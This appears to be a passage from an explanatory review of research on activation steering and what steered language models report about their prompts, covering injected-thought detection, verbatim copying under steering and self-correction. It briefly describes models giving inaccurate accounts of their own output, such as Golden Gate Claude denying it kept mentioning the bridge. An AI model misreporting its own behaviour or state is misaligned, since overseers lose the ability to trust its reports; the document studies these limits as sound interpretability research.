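# What steered language models say about the text they were given

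## How steering works and what a report about an input is

Activation steering changes what a language model does while it runs, without retraining it or changing its prompt. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and this moves the reply toward some topic, tone or behaviour. Most work on steering aims to control models, for example by making them politer or more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Since 2025 some researchers have also used it to test what models say about themselves and about the text they have read. Researchers can check these statements because they know both what the text was and how they changed the activations. The open questions are whether a steered model can still correctly report what text it received, and whether it can tell a change in that text from a change in its activations.

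### From text to the stored prompt

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, has 32 layers; OLMo-2-32B has 64. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer adds its result to the vector, making it a running total called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. A token's activation at a given layer is the value of its running total at that layer.

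Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer in two steps, where hᵢ is the activation of token i:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

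Attention matters most here because it is how a reply draws on the prompt. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel. For every earlier token j, a head uses that token's activation to compute a key kⱼ, which governs how much attention the token gets, and a value vⱼ, which governs what it contributes. The head also computes a query q for the current token. Its output is the weighted average of the values, where the weight on token j is exp(q·kⱼ/√d) and d is the dimension of the key.

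The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the reply grows, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. Engineers call this store the KV cache, though "stored prompt" is a plainer name. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) work directly on it in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. When a model repeats a sentence from its prompt, the computation at the reply tokens uses the stored keys and values, which come from activations, rather than the letters. Changing the activations therefore changes the model's record of the text without changing the text.

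### Adding a vector

The steering formula is short:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is a token's activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. Every later layer uses h′ instead of h. Earlier layers have already processed the token, so steering doesn't change the keys and values they stored for it. This is one way a steered model might still recover the original wording.

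Experiments obtain v in different ways. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wanted vectors that each stand for one concept. Lindsey gave the company's Claude models the request "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. Lindsey then did the same for 100 baseline words, such as "desks" and "gondolas", and subtracted their average activation from the activation for the word of interest. This mostly cancels out what all such requests have in common, such as being a request that needs a reply, and what remains should be specific to the concept, such as bread. A second method subtracts the activations for two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, subtracting the activation for a control prompt from the activation for text in capitals gives a vector for "all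 caps".

"Should be" is the right strength of claim, because Lindsey concedes that the vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one. The recording also comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about the word, so the bread vector may hold something like "about to speak of bread" as well as the idea of bread. That could matter a good deal in an experiment on what a model says.

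Values of α can't be compared directly between studies, because the strength of the steering also depends on the length of v, the normal size of the model's activations and the number of layers that receive the vector. Lindsey tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at a single layer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used 20, spread over layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer model.

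### Which tokens get the vector

The formula leaves open which tokens to steer, and for reports about an input a great deal hangs on the choice.

If the researcher steers only the prompt tokens, the model generates its reply normally but draws on an altered record of the prompt, so a wrong report must have come from that record. If the researcher steers only the reply, the record is intact, but the model is pushed toward the concept throughout its answer and may misreport a text it stored correctly. Steering both mixes the two causes. Zhu and Zhu point out that steering can also affect a report through the generated text, since each token becomes part of the context for the next. Once a steered model has written "ocean", that word is in the context for every later token.

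Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, give an idea of how much the position matters. For two small models they looked for the lowest strength at which most replies began to come out corrupted or incoherent:

| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
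| All reply tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and reply tokens | 3 | 3 |

Steering at every position in the prompt breaks these models at a tenth or less of the strength at which they still work when steered across the whole reply. The replies stopped at 32 tokens and the thresholds are rough, so the ratio is not a reliable constant. But a study that reports "strength 5" without giving the positions leaves out information needed to judge how heavily the model was steered.

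Steering can also affect a model's output after the intervention ends. In one example from Zhu and Zhu, adding a vector only at the final prompt token made a model begin its reply with "Sorry" and continue refusing a request for drug synthesis steps. Their experiments do not show whether the refusal continued because of the altered activations or because the model had already written "Sorry".

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had a model write passages about two meaningless "zones" with steering off. They then ran the same text through the model again, adding a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states only on the turns about one of the zones. Finally, they turned steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The visible text was identical in every condition, but the choice still shifted with the strength of the vector, and the shift was robust in five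 of the seven models. The model's stored representation of the prompt can thus hold a trace of steering that doesn't appear in the transcript but can affect what the model does later. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also apply a vector during an earlier turn and remove it before the question, but they ask models about the injection itself.

### Three questions for a steered model

An input report is a model's statement about the text it was given. Such statements answer at least three different questions, and a model can get one right and another wrong.

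When a researcher asks a steered model what a text said, the model has to report the text's wording. This is a reading task that steering makes harder, and it requires no knowledge of the model's own workings. The researcher can check the answer by comparing it with the text.

The question "Was anything odd about it?" asks about the condition of the input, but it can also be taken to ask about the model's processing. If a researcher steered the activations on an ordinary sentence, the correct answer is "no" for the sentence and "yes" for the processing. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) asks the model whether it noticed "any unusual patterns or thoughts" when processing a given sentence, which suggests the question is about the processing. A model that replies that the sentence was garbled may be responding to a real disturbance but wrongly attributing it to the text.

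To answer a question about source, the model has to say whether someone altered the text or the model's internal state. This requires separating two causes that may look much alike to the model, whereas it could pass a test of oddness by reacting to anything unexpected. The standard detection prompts don't include the question of source. One prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), similar to Lindsey's, has the model answer 1 for no injected thought and 2 for an injected one, with no option for altered text.

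### Lindsey's four criteria

When a model attributes something to its own internal state, we need a standard for deciding whether to take the claim seriously. Lindsey proposes four conditions for what the paper calls introspective awareness.

Accuracy comes first: the description has to be true. A model that claims knowledge it does not have fails here.

To be grounded, a description must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model. This is correct but not grounded, because the model learned the sentence in training and would output it without examining its internal state.

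Internality requires that the causal path from a model's internal state to its report stay inside the model and not run through its own written output. In Anthropic's earlier demonstration "Golden Gate Claude", the model was steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge and talked about it incessantly. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) notes that the model seemed unaware of the obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly, which is evidence anyone could have found in the transcript.

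The last condition, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to demonstrate. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about and steers it toward the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the steering supplies "love". The sentence is accurate and grounded, and it did not depend on reading earlier output. Yet the model may not have represented the fact that it was thinking about love until it produced the word. Lindsey requires such a representation to exist before or during the report, and admits that the experiments do not demonstrate it directly. They test for it indirectly by asking a yes-or-no question, because steering toward "love" does not by itself produce the word "yes".

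These criteria apply to the model's answers about source, and to its answers about oddness when it places the oddness in itself. They don't apply to a correctly copied sentence, which makes no claim about an internal state.

### The injected-thought experiment

Lindsey's basic experiment is a test based on the yes-or-no idea. In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. Steering starts at the line break before "Trial 1" and continues to the end of the reply. The stored explanation of the experiment is therefore unaffected by the vector, but the vector affects both the question and the answer.

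Lindsey used vectors for 50 words, among them "dust", "poetry" and "algorithms", and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before or while naming the concept. The last rule is meant to enforce internality, because a model that writes "amphitheaters" before reporting an injection could be reading its own output.

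Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at its best setting, a layer roughly two thirds of the way up and a strength of 2. The production models, those Anthropic had released to customers, gave no false positives in 100 control trials with no vector present. The 20 percent figure represents about ten successes in 50 trials, so its standard error is nearly six points, and choosing the best layer and strength after a sweep slightly inflates it. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. That result also depends partly on how Anthropic finished training the models, since some variants trained against refusals often claimed injections that had not happened.

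Still, the difference between 20 percent and zero is hard to attribute to chance, and a simple bias toward "yes" does not obviously explain it. Lindsey steered Opus 4.1 in the same way on 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and the rate of yes answers did not rise. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues later found in another model that answers to questions it tends to get wrong can shift a good deal. Random vectors had less effect than concept vectors. They had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length the model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials.

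The failures are at least as informative about input reports. At low strengths, the model usually denied any injection. At high strengths, it lost track of the question, and one reply under the "dust" vector described a faint speck of dust as if it were physically there. Between these extremes, the model gave replies such as "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had plainly affected the output, but the model's report about the vector was wrong.

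All of these results come from models of 2025 and earlier. Anthropic published its summary on 29 October 2025, and Lindsey had finished the experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20 percent figure applies to one model of that year and does not indicate the rate in later ones. Later studies have kept the set-up, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reuses the prompt almost word for word. That prompt contains no question about the wording of the input. To test whether the model could report the wording, Lindsey applied the vector to the tokens of a single sentence instead and asked the model to repeat the sentence.

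## Copying a sentence word for word while steered

A concept vector comes from activations that some text produced, so adding one might make a model misread its prompt. When a steered model says it is thinking about bread, it may be responding as if the word "bread" were in the prompt. Lindsey tested this in a second experiment by showing a Claude model an ordinary sentence and adding the vector for an unrelated word to the tokens of that sentence. He asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it thinks about when reading it. At a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 copied the sentence correctly in one run and named the injected word in another.

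### How the test works

Lindsey drew 50 random pairings from the 50 concept vectors of the detection experiment and a list of 50 short sentences, such as "The book fell open to page 217." Lindsey steered only the sentence, not the instruction before it or the reply after it, so the vector could influence the reply only through the stored prompt.

Lindsey calls the scoring standard an exact string match. According to the appendix, a program converted the sentence and the reply to lower case and checked whether the reply contained the sentence. A wrong word therefore counted as a failure, but a changed capital or extra words before or after the sentence did not. The reply could be at most 15 tokens long, which left little room for a preamble.

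Exact-match scoring has the advantage that nobody has to judge what the model meant, but it gives every imperfect copy the same zero. If "bread" replaced "book" in the copy, that would suggest the model had treated the vector as text, whereas a garbled copy would only suggest that steering had damaged the model's ability to copy.

For the other task, the reply could be at most five tokens long. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then picked the word most related to the reply from a list of ten that included the injected word. A random reply would pass 10 percent of the time. Because the judge had to pick a word, a reply only loosely related to the injected word could pass.

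When comparing models, Lindsey counted a pair as a success only if the model got both tasks right. A model is very unlikely to copy a sentence correctly by luck, so it would get both tasks right by luck at most 10 percent of the time.

The instruction comes before the sentence in both prompts. Because attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones, the instruction can affect how the model processes the sentence, so the model's stored record of the sentence can differ between the two tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't strictly show a model getting two answers from the same record. Putting the instruction after the sentence would have ensured that the record was the same for both tasks.

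### Where copying holds up

Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 at layers throughout the model. Opus 4.1 succeeded at both tasks at intermediate strengths within a certain band of layers. The best layer was about two thirds of the way up the model, the same one that worked best for detection.

"Intermediate" implies that the combination fails at both low and high strengths, probably for different reasons. A weak vector barely changes the sentence, so the model should copy it easily but has little of the concept to report. A strong vector makes the concept easy to report but may cause copying errors. In the detection experiment, high strengths produced garbled text and false claims about the input, but the vector also stayed on during the reply. Here it was off during the reply, so a failed copy suggests a problem with the stored sentence or with how the model retrieved it.

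Lindsey ran the comparison on nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. All nine scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey left out the "helpful-only" variants of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which had less training to refuse requests, because they did not follow the answer format.

Each model's score comes from its best layer and steering strength, which inflates the score somewhat. With 50 pairs, a true rate of 10 percent has a standard error of about four points, so if a sweep covered 50 settings, the best would reach roughly 20 percent by chance. Only a score above that is much evidence of a true rate higher than 10 percent.

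Every model passed this test, although most did poorly at detection. This test requires less. Neither prompt mentions an injection or where a word came from. A model can answer "bread" without detecting anything unusual, much as it might answer "ocean" after reading about seashells. A correct copy shows that the model did not insert the concept into the text, but not that it could report, if asked, that "bread" was missing from the line and present in its activations. The experiment is about distinguishing "thoughts" from text, but the experimenter makes that distinction by choosing which question to ask.

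Lindsey is cautious about the result too, calling it an existence proof and not a claim about how general the ability is. One reason is that the Opus models did substantially worse when the prompt left out "Answer immediately". Lindsey reports this as an informal observation and doesn't say which task suffered. Without those words, a model may be more likely to open with a preamble and reach the limit of five or 15 tokens before answering. If so, the drop has little to do with steering. Lindsey still used the copying measure again, as a control in an experiment on words that someone else had inserted.

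### Why the original wording can survive

The most natural explanation is based on how a transformer stores its prompt. Suppose the researcher adds the steering vector to the activations at the sentence's tokens after layer L.

1. Layers 1 to L process the sentence before the vector arrives, so their keys and values are identical to those of a normal run. This follows from the architecture and needs no experiment.

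2. Those untouched records contain the words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Anthropic researchers describe the activation at the first layer as holding little more than the identity of the current token. This step is on firm ground as well.

3. When the model writes its copy, attention heads in layers 1 to L fetch the next word from these records. This is an inference. Lindsey did not observe which heads the Claude models used.

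4. The fetched word then gets through the remaining layers, although attention there can also pick up the altered records of the sentence. Correct copies show that the right word did win in the end, but they don't show by what route.

A late injection should interfere little with copying because it leaves most of the stored record intact. In a model with 64 layers, a vector added after layer 42 preserves about two thirds of the record, while one added after layer 10 preserves less than a sixth, and the heads that do the copying may be in later layers. When the vector is added at many layers, as in the work of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, only the record below the lowest of those layers stays intact.

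However, the altered records above layer L may still contain the wording. Steering adds the same vector at every token of the sentence, so the differences between words may largely remain. The model could then copy from the upper layers as well, and a successful copy would not be evidence that it used the lower ones.

A researcher could separate the two more directly by blocking the reply's attention to the sentence in layers 1 to L, leaving it intact in later layers, and checking whether the model can still copy the sentence. Lindsey did not run this test, and says the experiments were not meant to identify a mechanism.

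### Different heads for different questions

The layer argument explains the copy, but not how the same model can answer "bread" when the instruction changes. Lindsey suggests that the two instructions engage different attention heads. "Repeat the line" may engage heads in earlier layers, which retrieve the words, while the question about a thought may engage heads in middle or late layers, where the record contains the concept. Alternatively, both kinds of information may be in the same layers but along different directions in the activation, with separate heads reading each. Lindsey is speculating, and doesn't find this very remarkable, since models have to match mechanisms to instructions for almost every task.

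Work on unsteered models supports part of the idea. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies two sets of attention heads that models can use to copy from a prompt. "Token induction heads" copy the exact tokens, and "concept induction heads" copy the meaning. Disabling the concept heads made models worse at translating and at finding synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect exact copying. With the token heads disabled, models could still do those tasks but could no longer copy nonsense strings. When 32 token heads were disabled, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated.

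Verbatim copying therefore has its own mechanism, at least in the models tested. This is limited support, because the concept heads in these experiments carry the meaning of the text itself, and an injected "bread" is unrelated to it. The result suggests examining failed copies more closely. They should read like paraphrases if strong steering damages the verbatim mechanism first, but drift toward the injected concept or become incoherent if it damages the stored sentence as a whole. Lindsey's pass-or-fail score can't distinguish these cases, but reading the replies could.

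The evidence for the other half of the proposal comes from Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), who looked for the heads behind reports of an injection in three open models in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They steered one of ten labelled tokens and asked the model which one had been steered. Small groups of heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selecting head was in layer 17 of 32. This fits the idea that reports about injections depend on a few specialised heads fairly far up the network. But Zou and colleagues did not test copying, so we don't know whether a model without those heads would still repeat its prompt correctly. If it did, that would be much better evidence for a division of labour than anything available now.

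In Anthropic's July 2026 paper, the researchers identified, for each word in the vocabulary, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. When they suppressed the part of the activations made up of these directions, the model could still parse its input and write fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. If reading a text does not depend on the representations that a model can readily put into words, then adding one more of them need not interfere with reading. This is an extrapolation, because removing these representations is a different intervention from adding one.

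A model can also represent an unrelated concept while copying a sentence without any steering. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes an example in which Anthropic told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. The words "bridge" and "California" appeared in Claude's internal representations while it copied.

Lindsey had found something similar by asking models to write a sentence while thinking about a topic such as aquariums. The activations on the sentence resembled the aquarium vector more closely than when Lindsey told the model not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1 the resemblance faded to its normal level by the last layer, where the next word is decided, but in the Claude 3 models it persisted to the end. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a post on the forum LessWrong,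 reports a weaker version of the same effect in an open model. These cases make Lindsey's copying result less surprising, because they show that models already keep ideas active without writing them down. However, they concern the tokens a model is writing, not the stored record of a text it has read.

### Other models, and the same question with pictures

Nobody seems to have repeated the copying test on another company's language model. Researchers have concentrated on detection instead, as in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and *Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong post covering 14 open models. The post mentions that some models can tell injected thoughts from text, but its experiments don't test this.

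*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes another attempt at detection, with no successes in 400 steered trials. At lower strengths the model wrote coherently but did not mention the concept, and at higher strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. This bears on copying because Lindsey's result depends on a range of strengths in between, where the concept is available and the text is still coherent. Llama may not have such a range, or it may have one only when the vector is confined to the input.

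The closest test on models other than Claude uses pictures instead of sentences. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that take both images and text. On each trial, the model had to report in a single reply what object it saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. This is harder than Lindsey's version because the model itself has to separate what it saw from what was injected.

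Only Gemma-3-27B named injected concepts more often than ordinary steering would explain. With a blank grey image and the steering vector applied to the reply, in 35 percent of trials it reported an injection, named the concept and did not claim to see it. That rate fell to 3 percent when the image showed some other object. Gemma still usually named the visible object correctly, but it mostly stopped reporting the injected thought. With the injection at a slightly earlier layer, it attributed both the object and the concept to the right source in 9 percent of trials.

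So the report about the input was the more reliable of the two, as one might expect from Lindsey's experiment, but steering could still distort it. With the grey image, Gemma claimed to see the injected object in none of the trials at the lowest strength, 23 percent at twice that strength and 51 percent at four times. The prompt's wording also affected these false claims. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues deleted a sentence telling the model that an injected thought is separate from the image, they rose from 23 to 65 percent.

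The study also partly tests the layer argument, because some trials added the vector to the image tokens, just as Lindsey added it to the sentence tokens. These vectors came from the model's activations on pictures. When they were added at layer 21 of 62, Gemma said the absent object was visible in nearly half of the trials and almost never mentioned an injection. A stronger vector at layer 5 produced such reports in 62 percent of trials. Vectors added at layers 29 and 37 produced none.

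That is roughly what one would expect if the model has finished processing the image by then, so that later changes can't affect the result. But this explanation also predicts that a vector added before the first layer would have an effect, and it had none either.

A second experiment points to the same layers. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma an object, injected a different concept into the reply, and replaced the image's activations with those from a grey image from a chosen layer onward. Replacing them from layer 5 or 15 restored correct thought reports to about 33 percent. Replacing them only from layer 25 or later did not, and Gemma instead claimed to see the injected object in 69 to 77 percent of trials. The image information that suppressed those reports had evidently reached the text tokens by layer 25, about 40 percent of the way through the network.

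If Claude reads sentences on a similar schedule, a vector added two thirds of the way up the network would arrive well after the words became available to read, and we should expect Lindsey's correct copies. But a model often takes in the gist of an image once, while it has to go back to the stored prompt to copy each word of a sentence. The image results also track reports of thoughts more closely than the accuracy of what the model says it saw. They make the layer argument more plausible for text without settling it, and they suggest that copying should be most fragile when the vector is added to the sentence in the first third of the network.

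## Returning to the question asked while steering continues

In Lindsey's copying test, the vector was off while the model wrote its answer. If the vector stays on to the end, it keeps pushing the reply off topic, yet some models still occasionally return to the user's question. They break off, write something like "wait, that's not right", and answer it. There is fairly good evidence that a model that does this still has access to its prompt. The restart can mostly be explained by the model reading what it just wrote, which is simpler than supposing that it detected a fault in itself.

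### Golden Gate Claude

Golden Gate Claude was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic opened to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. Its researchers had found a feature, a pattern of activity that appears when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it, and had turned it up, so the model kept bringing up the bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), when a user asked how to spend $10, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

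One user asked for an apple pie recipe that left out the bridge. According to the news site Transformer's article *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, the model produced a few steps before writing that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". It began a new paragraph with "Whoops, let me start over…" and then gave up, writing that it could not picture making an apple pie without the bridge.

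In that answer, the model correctly reported its input. It restated the user's condition, so it still had the request and failed only to satisfy it. It could have noticed the offending sentence in its own reply without detecting the amplified feature. According to Transformer, this behaviour led Lindsey to ask whether a model could also detect the unusual internal state behind such a slip.

Golden Gate Claude often failed to notice what it had written itself. In a conversation that riceissa (2024) published as *golden gate claude, round 1*, the user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, and it denied doing so. The user then proposed a game in which the model could not mention the bridge or San Francisco, and it admitted its slips only after the user pointed them out. Mowshowitz (2024) reports in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* that when Anthropic turned up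 a feature for slurs, Claude alternated between using slurs and condemning itself for using them. People shared these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often a steered model notices its own lapses.

### Five models and 38 questions

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model recovers from irrelevant steering during its reply. They call this behaviour endogenous steering resistance.

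The researchers asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. For each reply, they picked a feature unrelated to the question and added its vector at every token the model generated. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into thousands of directions, each ideally standing for one kind of content. The researchers excluded the 100 features most active in a normal answer to the question. They also excluded the more abstract features, because models have trouble recognising their effects as digressions.

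Here too only intermediate strengths were useful, so the team set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on first attempts. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each attempt on how well it addressed the question and avoided the steered topic. Haiku counted a new attempt only where the steered model explicitly started over, so returning to the question without doing so did not count. A reply was classed as a recovery if it contained several attempts and the last scored higher than the first.

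Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8 percent of 4,877 replies. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each recovered in under 1 percent. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4 percent of replies, compared with at most 1.2 percent for the others, and about half of its restarts improved the answer. With steering off, the models never started over in 7,892 replies. The result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since Llama-3.3-70B also recovered in 3.6 percent of 278 replies when steered with vectors made from the titles of random Wikipedia articles.

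The experiment can't isolate the effect of size, the obvious explanation for the gap between models, because the models also differ in training and in where they were steered. The team steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, about 41 percent of the way through the model, and three of the four smaller models at around 60 percent. An earlier injection leaves more layers in which the model can counteract it. The team chose layer 33 because it gave better results, and concedes that this could introduce bias. Still, Gemma-2-27B almost never recovered, though the team steered it at 48 percent, also earlier than those three models.

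The post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* notes that Llama-3.3-70B dates from December 2024 and asks for experiments on larger models. Hodgeson (2026) reports in *Endogenous Steering Resistance* that AE Studio, the research company where most of the team works, has a grant from the UK AI Security Institute for broader tests.

### A wrong answer about probability

McKenzie and colleagues reproduce most of one recovery on the project's web page. The user wrote "Explain how to calculate probability." The vector, applied at a strength of 9.4, came from a feature for lists of human body positions.

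Llama-3.3-70B first wrote that there are several ways to calculate probability, "depending on the position of the body". Its instructions for the standing position were to stand with feet together, lean slowly forward with arms crossed and eyes closed, wait a few seconds, and count each "ting" or "zap" in the body. It wrote that the number of positions felt would be directly proportional to the probability of the event. The sitting position required a chair, a straight back and straight legs.

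The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", followed by a statement that these methods were not real and an apology for the confusion. It described probability as the branch of mathematics that deals with how likely events are, and began a list of actual methods, the first of which was counting the possible outcomes.

The judge gave the body positions 0 and the second attempt 75. The vector was evidently still affecting the output, because the corrected answer includes a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule about how light bends.

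The model corrected only the text of its reply. It called the methods false, which anyone could tell by reading them, and did not mention anything pushing the reply toward bodies. It had also never entirely lost the subject, since even the nonsense was about probability.

### Giving the nonsense to an unsteered model

If reading off-topic text causes the restart, an unsteered model should also start over when it reads the same text. McKenzie and colleagues inserted the first 500, 1,100, 1,500 or 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic replies at the start of an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B's reply, as if the model had written them, and let it continue.

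The unsteered model started over in 7.0 percent of cases after the shortest opening and in 11.3 to 13.5 percent after the longer ones. About 95 percent of these restarts improved the answer. When the same model answered the same questions with steering on and no inserted text, it started over in 2 to 3 percent of replies, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

The model corrected itself even without a steering vector, when there was no disturbance to detect. A restart is therefore poor evidence of introspection in Lindsey's sense, which excludes reports that depend on the model reading its own output. The figures probably also understate how often the unsteered model noticed the problem, because the judge did not count cases where the model returned to the question without comment.

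The evidence that steering makes restarts rarer is weaker than the evidence that it makes them less successful. The team needed long off-topic openings, which excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. Across all the questions, the steered model's restart rate was 7.4 percent, within the range for the unsteered model. The 95 percent success figure comes from only about 73 restarts, some of them from openings of different lengths cut from the same replies. But the gap in success is large, and the obvious cause is that nothing was pulling the unsteered model's second attempt off topic.

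The control shows that reading the text is enough to trigger a restart, but a steered model might also use some internal signal. An experiment could test this by keeping the vector on, replacing the drifting text with a sound answer, and counting how often the model still writes "wait". Restarts in that condition could not be responses to bad text.

When the team told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent of replies and recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Telling the model that a particular feature was steering it and that it should ignore that feature also helped, but less. This fits the idea that the model checks its text better than the idea that it checks its activations, although the most effective instruction also asked for the behaviour that the judge was counting.

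A model can also learn to announce corrections more often without getting better at making them. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on artificial examples in which a reply goes off topic, admits it and starts again. With more of these examples in the training data, the model started over more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The words "wait, that's not right" are therefore weak evidence of improvement by themselves, and what the model writes next matters more.

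### Staying on topic after the restart

A model may start over because it reads its own output, but that doesn't explain why the new attempt goes better, since the same vector is still present. Part of the reason is that once a reply contains a few sensible sentences about probability, more of them become likely.

McKenzie and colleagues measured how much an on-topic opening helps, using 447 recoveries from Llama-3.3-70B, with steering on throughout and a simple score for relevance. With no opening text, the model averaged 8.7. When it continued from an on-topic opening written without steering, the same length as the corrected part of the original reply, it averaged 30.4. The text that followed the correction in the original replies averaged 54.5.

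Ordinary on-topic context therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The paper considers several explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may be more useful context than a generic opening, or starting over may activate other internal mechanisms. The model might also use the disturbance as a clue to what it should suppress. Of these explanations, the last would be the closest to sensing the steering.

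Selection may also explain some of the gap. The team picked these 447 cases because the model had recovered in them, so the text after the correction was likely to score well. It did not select the continuations from inserted openings on that basis. Generating new continuations from the same corrections, with the vector still on, would make the comparison fairer.

### Features that respond to a mismatch

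To look for the mechanism inside the model, McKenzie and colleagues took one unsteered answer to each of the 38 questions and shuffled the answers so that each followed the wrong question. Without steering the model, they then searched for features whose activity differed between the right and wrong pairings, and found 26. Both sets contained the same questions and answers, so any real difference had to come from how well each answer fitted its question.

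The team then repeated the steering experiment with the 26 features held at zero, and again with random features of similar activity held at zero:

| Features held at zero | Replies | Started over | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected features | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random features, 26 at a time | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Without the selected features, the model restarted 25 percent less often, and its first attempts were about as good as before. So the features contribute to restarting, but about three quarters of the restarts happen without them.

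It is harder to tell what they contribute. About half were as active on matched answers as on mismatched ones, or more active. Several have labels about hesitation, dismay or the need to correct something, so removing them may interfere more with writing an apology than with detecting an error. An earlier draft called the whole set "off-topic detectors", and the final paper uses the more cautious "self-correction-associated". On 20 new questions, with about 240 replies per condition, removing all 26 reduced restarts from 23 to 14 but recoveries only from 12 to 9.

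The features were also 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part of a recovery as in replies that were right the first time, and their activity began to change before the model wrote its correction. Features that respond to a mismatch between question and answer should behave this way even if the model detects the mismatch only from the text.

### How much of the question the model needs

A model can recover only if information about the original question reaches its second attempt. The design makes this fairly easy, because McKenzie and colleagues describe adding the vector only to generated tokens, which leaves the stored question intact at every layer. In Lindsey's copying test, by contrast, the vector altered the record of the sentence in the later layers. Endogenous steering resistance is therefore evidence that a model can use an intact record while steering pushes its reply elsewhere,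 but it doesn't show whether the model could read a damaged one.

Even an intact record may not always be necessary. In the probability example, the model could have picked up the subject from its own nonsense, which kept mentioning probability. The apple pie answer is better evidence that the model used the question, since a recipe would not normally reveal that the user had excluded the bridge. The 26 features also suggest that the model makes some use of the question, because they were found by comparing how the same answers fitted different questions. A more direct test would be to block the reply's attention to the prompt just after "wait" and check whether the model could still answer.

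Adding a single instruction roughly quadrupled recoveries at about the same level of initial disruption, so in many of the replies that failed to recover, the model must have had enough information to return to the question but did not. The low recovery rate therefore does not show that the model has usually lost track of the question.

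## When steered models describe their input wrongly

A steered model that breaks off and answers the question must still have access to the prompt, or at least to the prompt's topic. Other steered models make false statements about their input, for example that there is dust in front of them, that they can feel hands, or that a Spanish text is French. Such a statement can arise in at least four ways, so it does not by itself show what steering did to the stored prompt.

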